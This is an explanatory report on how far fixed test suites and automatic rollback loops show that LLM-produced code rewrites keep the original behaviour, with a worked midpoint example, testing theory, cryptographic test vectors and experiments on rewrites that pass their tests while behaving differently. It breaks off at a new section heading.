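# Fixed Test Suites and Automatic Rollback as Evidence for LLM Code Rewrites

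## What a code rewrite, a test vector and a rollback policy are

A code rewrite replaces working software with new code that should behave the same way. Programmers have long done this by hand to make a program faster or easier to maintain, or to move it into another programming language. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, now do it on request. The usual check is a set of automated tests that run the new code on stored inputs and compare its outputs with stored answers. Many systems add an automatic rollback, which discards any version that fails a test and restores the previous one.

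The arrangement takes little effort, and nobody has to read the new code. It is harder to say how much it proves, partly because "works the same" can mean several different things.

### Kinds of rewrite

In this report, a code rewrite is a change that leaves a program's outward behaviour alone. Drew University's *Notes from Working Effectively with Legacy Code by Michael Feathers*, which covers a standard book on maintaining old software, lists four reasons for changing a program: adding a feature, fixing a bug, improving the design and optimising the use of resources. Only the last two count as rewrites here, along with translation into another programming language.

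*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) uses two prompts to request rewrites. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its function. One prompt tells the model to make a Python program run faster, and the other tells it to remove redundancy and make the program more concise. Both tell the model to return the code untouched if it cannot change it safely. Neither prompt describes the inputs the code will receive in use, so the model has to judge safety from the code alone.

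The best-known translation effort is TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the programme aims to automate the conversion of old C code into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C. It uses language models among other techniques. MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs the tests, which *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes. The tests treat whole programs differently from libraries, which are collections of functions for other programs to call. A translator may freely reorganise the inside of a whole program as long as the program's input and output stay the same. A library has to keep every function name and signature so that existing callers can switch to the Rust version without being changed.

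### A one-line example

Suppose a C function returns the midpoint of two whole numbers as `(a + b) / 2`, and a model rewrites it as `a + (b - a) / 2`. The two expressions are equal in algebra but can give different results in C, because integer division drops the fraction (rounding towards zero) and an `int` on most machines cannot exceed 2,147,483,647.

| a | b | `(a + b) / 2` | `a + (b - a) / 2` |
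|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1,500,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | overflow | 1,750,000,000 |
| −2,000,000,000 | 2,000,000,000 | 0 | overflow |

On the pair (10, 3), the old code halves 13 and gets 6. The new code halves −7 to get −3, then adds it to 10 and gets 7. The two versions always agree when 0 ≤ a ≤ b and a + b does not overflow. Outside that region, they agree on only some inputs. For example, when a > b ≥ 0 and the sum does not overflow, they differ by one whenever the sum is odd.

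This change prevents a crash in binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. In *Extra, Extra* (2006), the engineer Joshua Bloch disclosed that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library contained the first formula, which had been there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Once a list has about a billion entries, the sum of the two positions can overflow and turn negative, which crashes the search. A version that Jon Bentley had proved correct in a well-known textbook two decades earlier had the same flaw. The second formula was one of Bloch's repairs.

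The rewrite is safe inside a binary search because the search starts at position zero and continues only while the lower position is no greater than the upper one, so the midpoint line never receives a pair like (10, 3). But the rewrite changes some answers if the same line is the body of a public function whose callers may pass the numbers in any order. The change looks identical in both places, so a reviewer who sees only the changed text cannot tell whether it is safe.

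This kind of dependence is easy to overlook. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gives another small example, in which "if x equals 0 do A, otherwise do B" becomes "if x is greater than 0 do B, otherwise do A". The two versions behave the same as long as x is never negative, but at x = −1 the first does B and the second does A.

### Equivalence needs a domain and a list of observables

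Two programs are semantically equivalent if they show the same observable behaviour on every input in a stated domain. The definition is empty until somebody states the domain and says what counts as observable. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, write this out as a specification with four parts:

- D, the inputs that the comparison covers, including any relevant starting state;
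- O, the behaviour that a caller can observe;
- Γ, the assumptions about everything outside the program, such as files, clocks and libraries;
- τ, the policy on time limits and on programs that never finish.

Given these, the old and new programs are equivalent when, for every x in D, O(old(x)) = O(new(x)), with both programs running under Γ and τ. The observables in their scheme include the returned value, errors, effects on the outside world, changes to data that the caller can still reach, and whether the program finishes. Each observable needs its own comparison rule, such as exact equality, a numerical tolerance, or a comparison that ignores order. The specification must be fixed before anyone compares the programs, because otherwise a person who finds a disagreement can always declare that input out of scope.

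The two versions of the midpoint function are equivalent if D contains only ordered, non-negative pairs whose sum fits in an `int`. If D contains every pair of integers, one counterexample is enough to show that they are not equivalent.

The choice of observables can matter just as much. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, include execution time, heat and power consumption among the things a tester may observe. An optimisation is supposed to change the running time, so testers normally don't compare it. They may have to for a routine that handles secret keys, because an attacker can sometimes work out a key from how long the routine takes. Memory use should be compared if the code runs on a small controller with little memory. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter standard, comparing the final values of all the watched variables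 whether or not any outside program could detect a difference. A rewrite that removes an intermediate variable could fail that comparison and still be equivalent for every caller.

In C, it is harder to say what a faithful rewrite should preserve. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, which means that the compiler may do anything when a signed sum overflows. Bloch had to amend a repair for C after a reader pointed out that it still relied on an overflowing signed addition. When the old midpoint function is given 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the standard defines no behaviour for a rewrite to preserve. Okhravi and colleagues therefore use the compiled program as their reference. If it reliably produces some output on the test machine, the translation should produce the same output, even if the behaviour is undefined. They apply this principle cautiously and, for now, exclude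 test inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour from the automatic score.

A rewrite that fixes a bug is therefore not equivalent to the original if the input that triggers the bug is in D. Bloch's repaired search returns an answer on a list of two billion entries, where the old one crashed. This is an improvement, but it is still a change in behaviour. Fixing a bug can also cause harm. Suppose an old date function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and a billing program that calls it subtracts the extra day. If a rewrite corrects the function without flagging the change, the bills will be wrong. Feathers, in *Characterization Testing*, holds that programmers need to know when they are changing existing behaviour, whether or not they think that behaviour is right. Deciding whether the change is an improvement is a separate step, which requires knowing what the software is for.

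### Test vectors and where their answers come from

A test vector is a stored input paired with the output the code must give for it. For the midpoint function, "(2, 9) gives 5" is a test vector. Cryptographers have long used them. NIST's *CAVP Testing*, a page from the US standards institute, provides files of known answers for encryption algorithms such as AES. It states that checking a program against these files is informal and does not replace the institute's own validation.

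Test vectors for larger programs have to hold more. In TRACTOR, each vector can record the command-line arguments, typed input and environment settings, along with the expected output, error messages and return code. Vectors for libraries also record the starting state and the expected final state, and an extended format records which files the program created, changed or deleted. The tests check only the behavior that the format has a field for.

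A fixed suite is a set of such tests chosen before the rewrite and run unchanged on every attempt. It matters whether the rewriting system has seen the suite. Held-out inputs are test inputs that the system never saw and got no feedback on. TRACTOR similarly holds out whole programs. The competing teams received some of the programs six months before the evaluation and knew nothing about the rest.

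Testers call the source of the right answer an oracle. The oracle can be a written specification, a person who works out the answer or approves the output, or the old code itself, which is the most convenient for a rewrite. *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes Feathers's simple recipe for recording the old code's output. The programmer writes a test with an answer that is sure to be wrong, runs it, reads the real output in the failure message, and puts that output into the test as the expected answer.

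A recording describes what the code did, whether or not it was correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, note that such an oracle catches later changes but misses any bug that was already there. Tests written by language models often record existing behavior too, even when the tester wanted something else. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which models wrote tests from faulty code and carried the faults over into the tests, and the share of faults detected fell from 25% to about 14%.

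That is a serious defect for new software but a less serious one for a rewrite, because the old code is by definition the standard and a recording samples it directly. Answers taken from a specification can mislead here. If the old date function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year and the test vector has the correct answer, a faithful rewrite fails. Running the suite on the old code first exposes such conflicts. The TRACTOR team does this automatically, checking its vectors against the original C whenever someone proposes a change to the collection.

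A suite can pass a rewrite that changes behaviour, which is a false accept, or fail one that preserves behaviour, which is a false reject. The new version of the midpoint function passes a suite with the vectors (2, 9) and (10, 4), which is a false accept if the function is public. Adding the vector "(10, 3) gives 6" catches the change. But if the function serves only a binary search, that vector causes a false reject, because the search never produces that input.

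A suite's detection rate is the share of behaviour-changing rewrites that it rejects. Testers can't determine this rate by inspecting the suite, so they often add small faults to the code and measure the share that the suite detects, called the mutation score. Dristi and Dwyer instead use differential fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs, runs the old and new code on each, and compares the outputs. This method needs no stored answers, but it does need a copy of the old code that still runs.

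### The keep-or-revert loop

A keep-or-revert policy keeps a rewrite if it passes the suite and otherwise restores the previous code. The steps are these:

1. Save a snapshot, a copy of the current code (and sometimes of its data) to which the system can return.
2. Ask the model for a replacement.
3. Run the fixed suite on the replacement.
4. If every test passes, keep the replacement as the new current version. If any test fails, restore the snapshot.
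5. After a failure, stop or try again, perhaps with the failed tests added to the request.

People followed the rule before models did. In Increment's *Testing the boundaries of collaboration* (2019), the programmer Kent Beck describes how it came up at a coding camp in Norway in 2018. Beck already saved the code every time the tests passed. Another participant, Oddmund Strømme, argued that they should then also delete their changes every time the tests failed. Beck hated the idea but tried it because it was easy to try. The policy can be written as `test && commit || revert`, and the programmers who followed it began to work in very small steps so that they would lose little work when a test failed. More recently, in *Genie Sessions*, Beck has tried to get an AI coding agent to work the same way.

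*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact version for language models. It starts with a function f, a test suite T and a second function g that calls a model to propose new code. The loop runs f on T and leaves f unchanged if it passes every test. Otherwise, g receives f and the tests it failed, and returns a candidate f′. The loop then runs f′ on T and replaces f with f′ only if f′ passes every test. The loop uses no separate snapshot, and none is necessary, because f stays in place until a candidate has passed.

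Several details of this loop affect its value as evidence. It requests new code only when the current code fails a test, so it is a repair procedure, and the candidate is supposed to behave differently on at least one input. On inputs outside T, nothing requires f′ to behave as f did. The prompt also includes the tests that the candidate has to pass, so they are not held out. The algorithm retries after each failed candidate, with no limit on attempts. Qi and colleagues stress that ordinary program code, not the model, determines whether a candidate is accepted. This prevents the model from approving its own work, but it does not check inputs that the suite leaves out.

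Other published loops use different checks and rollback rules. *TDAD* (2026) saves the files before each change and restores them if a unit test fails. If the tests pass, a separate evaluator scores the new version, and the loop returns to the best version so far if the score has dropped. *ProgramGym* (2026), in which agents try to reproduce existing programs, requires only that the code compile into something that runs. If a stage fails, the system allows a limited number of fresh attempts before returning to the last version that compiled. Both are keep-or-revert policies, but being kept in *ProgramGym* is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, since code can compile and still compute the wrong thing.

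Some systems also have a retained original, which is the pre-rewrite code kept after acceptance as a fallback or for later comparison. A snapshot used only within the loop can be deleted once the tests pass, but a retained original can still be restored if a user finds a fault a month later. Restoring it does not undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending an email.

Suppose such a loop receives the public midpoint function, and its suite contains only ordered pairs. The new version passes, so the loop keeps it and never runs the restore step. This raises two questions. The first is what a pass shows about untested inputs, which depends on how someone chose the tests and how many there are. The second is what the restore rule changes. It removes versions that fail, but it may also make people more willing to let a model try repeatedly, and each new attempt is another chance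 for a wrong version to pass the same tests.

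## What a finite set of passing tests can prove

Passing a fixed suite proves only that the new code gave the required answers on the inputs in the suite. Any conclusion about other inputs needs a further premise, which can be about the code, for example that it only adds and multiplies, or about how somebody chose the tests.

### Why a pass settles so little by itself

For any program and finite suite of its recorded outputs, a second program can pass every test by copying the first everywhere except on one input outside the suite. If the domain is infinite, there are infinitely many such inputs, so infinitely many programs pass the suite but behave differently from the original. The number can be enormous even on a finite domain. For example, there are 16,384 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 127, and ten test vectors fix the answers on only ten of them. If every answer is also a whole number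 from 0 to 127, then 128^16,374 functions pass, and only one of them matches the original everywhere.

No tool can take every pair of programs and either find an input on which they differ or correctly report that there is none. Suppose P is a program that takes no input. Let A be a function that returns 0 for every whole number n. Let B run P for n steps, then return 1 if P has stopped by that point and 0 if it has not. A and B both finish on every input, and they are equivalent exactly when P never stops. A procedure that decided equivalence for any two programs would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Equivalence is therefore called undecidable. If P stops at step 1,000,001, A and B agree on every input up to a million, and a suite of a million tests on those inputs would not distinguish them. (A real computer has finite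 memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but there are far too many memory states to search.) Particular pairs of programs can still be easy to compare, and proof tools handle many of them.

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that passing one test set can show that a program has no errors, provided the rule for selecting tests is reliable and valid. Edsger Dijkstra had declared in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey by Zhu, Hall and May, defines the two properties. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one test set chosen under the rule passes all of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set chosen under the rule reveals that error. If the program had an error, it would fail some test set chosen under the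 rule, and by reliability it would then fail all of them, so passing one shows that it has no errors.

The midpoint function from the previous section shows why this is hard to use. The original is `(a + b) / 2`, the rewrite is `a + (b - a) / 2`, and callers may pass the two numbers in either order. The rule "any ten pairs with a ≤ b" is reliable for the rewrite because every such set passes, but it is not valid because no such set reveals the difference. The rule "any ten pairs" is valid because some sets contain a pair like (10, 3), but it is not reliable because other sets contain only pairs on which the two versions agree. The rule "any set that includes a pair with a > b and an odd sum" is both reliable and valid, but only someone who already knew how the versions differ would think of it.

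Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, showed that the difficulty is general. Howden calls a test set reliable for a program if it exposes an error whenever the program has one. Every program has a reliable set containing a single test, because one failing input is enough if the program is wrong, and any input will do if it is right. For the public midpoint function, (10, 3) is such a test. But Howden proved that no procedure can find a reliable set for every program.

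### Cases where a finite suite is a proof

The simplest exception is to test every input. A computer can compare the two midpoint functions on all 16,384 pairs from 0 to 127 in a fraction of a second. At a billion comparisons per second, a function of one 32-bit number takes about four seconds to test completely, while a function of two takes about 585 years. Exhaustive testing also requires that the output depend only on the listed inputs, not on a clock, a file or the result of an earlier call.

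Whether a suite is exhaustive depends on the stated domain. The rewritten midpoint function passes on all 8,256 integer pairs (a, b) from 0 to 127 with a ≤ b, which proves that it is safe inside a binary search of a list of up to 128 entries. These passes are no evidence about pairs with a > b.

Some kinds of program are so restricted that their outputs on a few inputs determine their outputs on all inputs. A polynomial of degree at most d, for example, is fixed by its values at d + 1 points. Suppose a model rewrites 3x² + 2x + 1 as (3x + 2)x + 1, which needs fewer multiplications. Both versions are polynomials of degree at most 2, so their difference is too, and it can be zero at no more than two points unless it is zero everywhere. If the versions agree at three points, they agree everywhere, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

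The tester has to know beforehand that both programs are polynomials, and of what degree. In exact arithmetic, both midpoint formulas are polynomials of degree one in two variables, and the values at any three points not on a line determine such a polynomial. The C versions agree at (0, 0), (2, 9) and (10, 4), which are not on a line, but differ at (10, 3). The theorem doesn't apply because integer division drops the fraction.

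Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, extend the idea to certain recursive functions, which call themselves on smaller inputs. They sort the functions into levels by the form of their definitions, and prove that two functions at level i are identical if they agree on every integer from 0 to i. One of their examples is a program that reverses a list. From its code they derive a function that gives the output's length for each input length, and the form of this function puts it at level 3. Testing the program on four lists, of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, is therefore enough to decide whether it always returns a list of the right length, but not whether it puts the items in the right order.

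*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves more generally that a finite set of test points can establish the equivalence of two programs if both belong to a known finite set S, and that the expected number of points is at most the logarithm of the size of S. This could apply to language models, because a model can write only finitely many programs of a given length. A finite test set must exist because it can include, for every two programs in S that differ, one input on which they differ. But finding those inputs requires working out which programs in S differ and where, which is the original problem. Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, gets a usable method by considering only control logic that fits a machine with a fixed set of states.

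A model's rewrite may fall outside any such class. If asked to speed up code that evaluates a polynomial, the model may add a lookup table or a special case for large x. The tester would have to inspect the new code as well as the old before relying on three points.

### What random tests can show

Random sampling needs no knowledge of the code. Suppose a rewrite behaves differently on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

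(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all n tests pass, the tester can state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 operations.

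| Random tests, all passed | Exact 95% upper limit on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |

The 95% means that a rewrite with p above the limit would pass every test less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular rewrite is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on how often the model makes such mistakes. The limit stays above zero however many tests pass.

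For pairs from 0 to 127, computed without overflow, the two versions of the midpoint function differ exactly when a > b and the sum is odd. Half of the 16,384 pairs have an odd sum, and a is larger in half of those, so the versions differ on 4,096 pairs. One random pair therefore exposes the change with probability p = 25%, ten pairs with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%, and twenty with probability 99.7%.

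A suite of ordered pairs never exposes the change, however large the suite is. Someone who ran all 8,256 ordered pairs and then applied the 3/n rule would conclude that p is below 0.04%, when it is 25%. The rule assumes that each test has probability p of hitting a difference, but for these tests the probability was zero. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a hand-picked suite. Such a suite may still be better than a random one, since the vector "(10, 3) gives 6" is certain to catch this change, and experienced testers try zeros, empty lists and the largest permitted values because mistakes are common there. But nobody can calculate how likely a faulty rewrite is to pass hand-picked tests from the number of tests alone, so that likelihood has to be measured on real faulty rewrites.

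The limit from random tests applies only to the distribution sampled, and Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative when that distribution matches actual use. Suppose callers of the public midpoint function pass the larger number first in one call out of 1,000. About half of those pairs will have an odd sum, so roughly one call in 2,000 gets a different answer. A suite of 100 recorded calls would miss the change about 95% of the time. Sampling all pairs evenly would find it almost at once, but would give the wrong estimate of how often users encounter it.

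The rewrite also has to be made before the test inputs are drawn, or at least without knowledge of them. Once the model has seen a randomly drawn suite, passing it no longer supports a statistical claim about correctness, because the model can write code that fits those inputs and fails on others.

Even with ideal sampling, the limit shrinks slowly. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement typical of aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the wait to 114 years. Repairing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose bugs earlier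 researchers had removed one at a time. They estimated that meeting the requirement would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Their argument is weaker for systems that handle few inputs and run quickly under test. They calculate that a system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to test each one would take only 16 days to test. Many rewrites replace short functions whose output depends only on their arguments, and the old code supplies the right answers automatically. If one comparison takes a microsecond, a thousand machines could bring the limit on p down to one in 10^15 in about five weeks. A program that uses files, network connections and data built up over months is much closer to the aircraft case. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues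 that such figures are possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all of them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### What coverage and mutation score measure

Few teams have a statistical bound for their suite, and many report its coverage instead. Statement coverage, often called line coverage, is the percentage of the program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage counts the jumps the program can make at each decision, and path coverage counts routes through the program from start to finish.

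The midpoint function has one statement and no decisions, so the vector "(2, 9) gives 5" achieves 100% on all three measures, and the rewrite passes it. Goodenough and Gerhart had already used examples to show that running every statement, or every path, can leave errors undetected, since the same line can give a correct result for one value and a wrong result for another.

Zhu and colleagues point out that coverage is the same whatever the result of the output check, so a suite that runs every line and checks nothing can score 100%. Coverage measured on the old code also may not hold for the rewrite. For example, a model might speed up a sorting function by adding a different method for lists of more than 1,000 items. A suite of short lists could cover all of the old code and never run the new method. Low coverage of the new code is a useful warning, because a test can't expose a mistake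 in a line it doesn't run.

Mutation score, the share of planted faults that a suite detects, is a more demanding measure. Each copy of the program with one planted fault is a mutant, and a test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The score leaves out mutants that happen to be equivalent to the original. For `(a + b) / 2`, a tool might change the plus to a minus or a multiplication, change the division to a multiplication, replace the 2 with a 3, or use one of the variables twice. The vector (2, 9) kills all of these mutants:

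| Mutant | Result on (2, 9), where the original gives 5 |
|---|---|
| `(a - b) / 2` | −3 |
| `(a * b) / 2` | 9 |
| `(a + b) * 2` | 22 |
| `(a + b) / 3` | 3 |
| `(a + a) / 2` | 2 |
| `(b + b) / 2` | 9 |

So a suite with one vector has a perfect mutation score on this set of mutants, and it still accepts the rewrite.

The argument for trusting the score anyway comes from *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which observed that tests that uncover simple errors are often effective against much more complex ones, and called this the coupling effect. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) adds a second assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, that a program by someone who understands the task is either correct or close to correct. It treats both ideas as questions to investigate, and proves them for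 some very restricted kinds of program.

Budd and colleagues also give a counterexample outside those limits. Two programs each receive the answers to four yes-or-no questions. The first performs an action if answers 1 and 3 are the same, and the second performs it if answers 2 and 4 are the same. A set of eight tests, out of sixteen possible inputs, kills every mutant of the first program. The second program passes all eight tests but disagrees with the first on all eight remaining inputs. They also prove that an automatic method for generating tests to separate a program from every non-equivalent program in some class would decide equivalence within that class, so no such method can exist for most programming languages.

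The competent programmer hypothesis may not fit a language model's rewrite well. The hypothesis concerns small mistakes in an otherwise correct program, but a model asked to make code faster may replace the whole algorithm. A high mutation score is good evidence that the suite would catch a changed operator or constant. Experiments are needed to determine how well the score predicts whether the suite would catch mistakes in a complete rewrite.

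### Cryptographic test vectors

Cryptography is about as favourable a setting as a fixed suite can have, because a published standard determines the right answer for every valid input and ordinary mistakes tend to spoil many outputs. AES with a 128-bit key makes 160 lookups in a 256-entry table to encrypt one 16-byte block. If a rewrite got one entry wrong, and the lookups fell evenly across the table, a random block would avoid the wrong entry with probability (255/256)^160, or about 53%. Ten random blocks would expose the mistake with probability 99.8%.

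NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* sets out the official US procedure for testing cryptographic algorithm implementations. The developer declares which options the code supports, and a NIST server generates matching inputs and checks the outputs the code returns. Only accredited laboratories can use the server whose tests can lead to a certificate. NIST never receives the code, so a certificate is evidence only about the code's outputs on the generated inputs. It is also only one of the requirements for approval of a complete cryptographic module under FIPS 140.

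A recent example is the testing of ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In the main tests specified in *ACVP ML-KEM* (Celi, 2026), the server either supplies a seed, and the code must return the right keys, or supplies a random message, and the code must return the right encrypted message and shared secret. *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (Frost, 2026) tested three libraries on 240 of NIST's public sample cases. Two libraries could run all 240, and the third, part of the Go programming language, could run 70 through its public functions. Every case that could run passed in all three repetitions.

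Frost cautions that the libraries could still share a defect that the 240 cases miss. NIST's server tests don't cover some requirements, such as erasing secrets from memory and generating strong random numbers. The results also don't rule out a leak through running time. A model could introduce such a leak while making one of these libraries faster, and the library could still pass every test vector.

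Tests on random valid inputs also miss the invalid inputs an attacker may choose. An attacker may send a public key that is not a point on the agreed mathematical curve, and if the receiving code doesn't check for this, its replies can leak the receiver's private key. A generator of valid keys never produces such an input, so if a model told to remove redundancy deletes the check, every test with valid keys still passes.

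*Project Wycheproof* (Bleichenbacher and Duong, 2016) describes how Google cryptographers built a collection of tests for this kind of problem by searching the research literature and turning most known attacks into tests. The first 80 or so tests uncovered more than 40 security bugs, and the team could recover private keys in some widely used libraries. Bleichenbacher and Duong warn that passing shows only that a library resists the attacks in the collection, not that it is secure. Volunteers now maintain the project, and C2SP's *Wycheproof* lists known attacks, inconsistencies in specifications and other implementation bugs among its targets.

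Some arithmetic bugs are too rare for random testing to find, even when every input is valid. In January 2015, OpenSSL's developers disclosed that the widely used cryptographic library sometimes gave a wrong answer when squaring large numbers. They put the chance of an error on a random input at 1 in 2^64 on one affected type of processor and 1 in 2^128 on the others. At a billion random tests per second, finding even the more frequent error would take about 585 years on average.

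Failures can also be concentrated where a tester doesn't look. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.5 trillion results of cryptographic operations from about 600 million Android devices. AES decryption failed 8,300 times in 39.1 billion attempts, or about once in 4.7 million. A developer who ran 1,000 tests at that rate would have about a 0.02% chance of seeing a failure. But that rate is an average that hides large differences between devices, and *DroidCCT* traced many of the errors in its data to faulty implementations on particular devices. Millions of passing runs on one phone therefore don't bound the failure rate on a different model.

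When a developer knows where a rare case lies, one stored test vector can catch a bug that billions of random tests might miss. ML-KEM includes a step that reads random-looking bytes and rejects those that are too large, so the number of bytes it needs varies. According to notes on the software catalogue Rust Digger, it needs more than 575 bytes with probability 2^−38, or about once in 275 billion runs. A rewrite that stopped reading at 575 bytes would pass almost any random suite. One set of vectors contains inputs, found by brute-force search, that need more than 575 bytes, and anyone can run them as ordinary tests.

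## Experiments on rewrites that pass their tests but behave differently

To measure how often real test suites accept faulty rewrites, researchers collect rewrites, use a method other than the suite to find the ones that changed behaviour, and count how many of those the suite accepted. In two experiments from 2026, the suites accepted about 22% and about 75% of the faulty rewrites. Much of the difference is due to where the faulty rewrites came from and how the researchers identified them.

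### Differential fuzzing as a measuring method

The hard part of differential fuzzing is generating the inputs. A fuzzer produces strings of bytes and keeps altering them, but most of these strings are not valid inputs. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted list. Someone has to write a generator that turns the bytes into valid inputs, and the two versions of the code are compared only on the inputs it produces. A generator that produces only ordered pairs, for instance, would never reveal that the rewritten midpoint function behaves differently from the original.

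In *DIFUZZI*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) use a language model to write the generator from the original program and at least one example input. The tool then checks that the generator compiles, that it turns 100 random byte strings into inputs without crashing, and that the original program runs normally on those inputs. If a check fails, the model uses the error messages to repair the generator, and the tool stops after three failed attempts. Once the generator passes, the fuzzer searches for inputs that reach new parts of either program, until it has 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds have passed.

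Anyone can confirm a mismatch by running both programs on the same input, but finding no mismatch is weaker evidence because the tool may have missed one. To estimate how much the tool misses, Dristi and Dwyer assembled 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. In half of the pairs, the second program was a copy of the first with one small planted change. In the other half, it was a separately written solution to the same task. They used the tests that came with the tasks, typically a hundred or more per task, to determine which pairs differed. The tool detected all the differing pairs with a planted change and 92% of those with a separate solution. Three language models that judged the pairs by reading the code detected 51% to 82% of the latter.

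The tool compares only return values or printed output, so it misses a rewrite that writes the wrong data to a file. It also treats an input as valid only if the original program handles it normally, so a rewrite that no longer raises an error on bad input will usually look equivalent. Both limits make the tool undercount differences. An input generator that is too permissive leads to overcounting, because the count then includes differences on inputs that no caller would send.

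### Accidental changes in small Python programs

Dristi and Dwyer had already used an earlier version of this method on rewrites, in the study that asked models to make code faster in one prompt and more concise in the other. They took 364 Python programs from three common coding benchmarks: all 164 from HumanEval, 100 from MBPP and 100 from APPS. HumanEval and MBPP contain single functions, and APPS contains complete programs. Six models rewrote every program under both prompts, producing 4,368 rewrites.

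Dristi and Dwyer removed 830 rewrites that timed out or did not compile, which left 3,538. They ran each rewritten function and its original on 2,000 generated inputs, and each complete program and its original on 1,000. GPT-4 drafted the rules for valid inputs, and people checked them. A rewrite counted as non-equivalent whether its behavior differed from the original's on one input or on all of them.

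| Model | Share of rewrites that changed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Codestral | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.6% |

Of the 3,538 rewrites, 933 (26.4%) changed behaviour. The rate was about 26% both for the prompt to simplify code and for the prompt to speed it up. It was higher for the complete programs in APPS (32.1%) than for the functions in MBPP (25.3%) and HumanEval (22.1%). It ranged from 8.5% for GPT-4o simplifying HumanEval functions to 50.9% for Codestral speeding up MBPP functions. Both prompts allowed a model to return a program unchanged, and Dristi and Dwyer do not report how often this happened, so the rate among programs that a model altered could be higher.

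They then ran the collections' own tests on the 933 rewrites that had changed behaviour.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Rewrites that changed behaviour | Of these, passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |
| All | | 933 | 202 (21.7%) |

So the suites detected about 78% of the changes in behavior. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading the 21.7% as a failure rate for all rewrites, and against applying it to every attempt a model makes. The 202 undetected changes are 5.7% of the rewrites in the analysis. Including the 830 discarded rewrites could raise or lower the detection rate. Any suite would reject code that does not compile, which would raise the rate. But a rewrite that hangs only on a large generated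 input might pass a suite of small inputs, which would lower it.

The fuzzer probably missed some changes too. If it missed 8% of them, as the later tool did on separately written programs, and all of those also passed the tests, the suites' miss rate would be about 28%.

APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its suites missed about as large a share. The small differences between the three rates could be due to chance. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code. Complete programs may also need more tests to reach the same detection rate because they can go wrong in more ways. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but the number of tests was clearly a poor guide to how much a suite would catch.

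All six models are well behind the best current ones, and the programs are short exercises. A current model would probably break fewer programs of this size, but the test suites might miss a larger share of its mistakes. Weak models make many crude errors, which almost any test exposes. If stronger models mostly avoid those, the remaining errors could be the kind that show up on unusual inputs.

### Requested changes to an agent's own code

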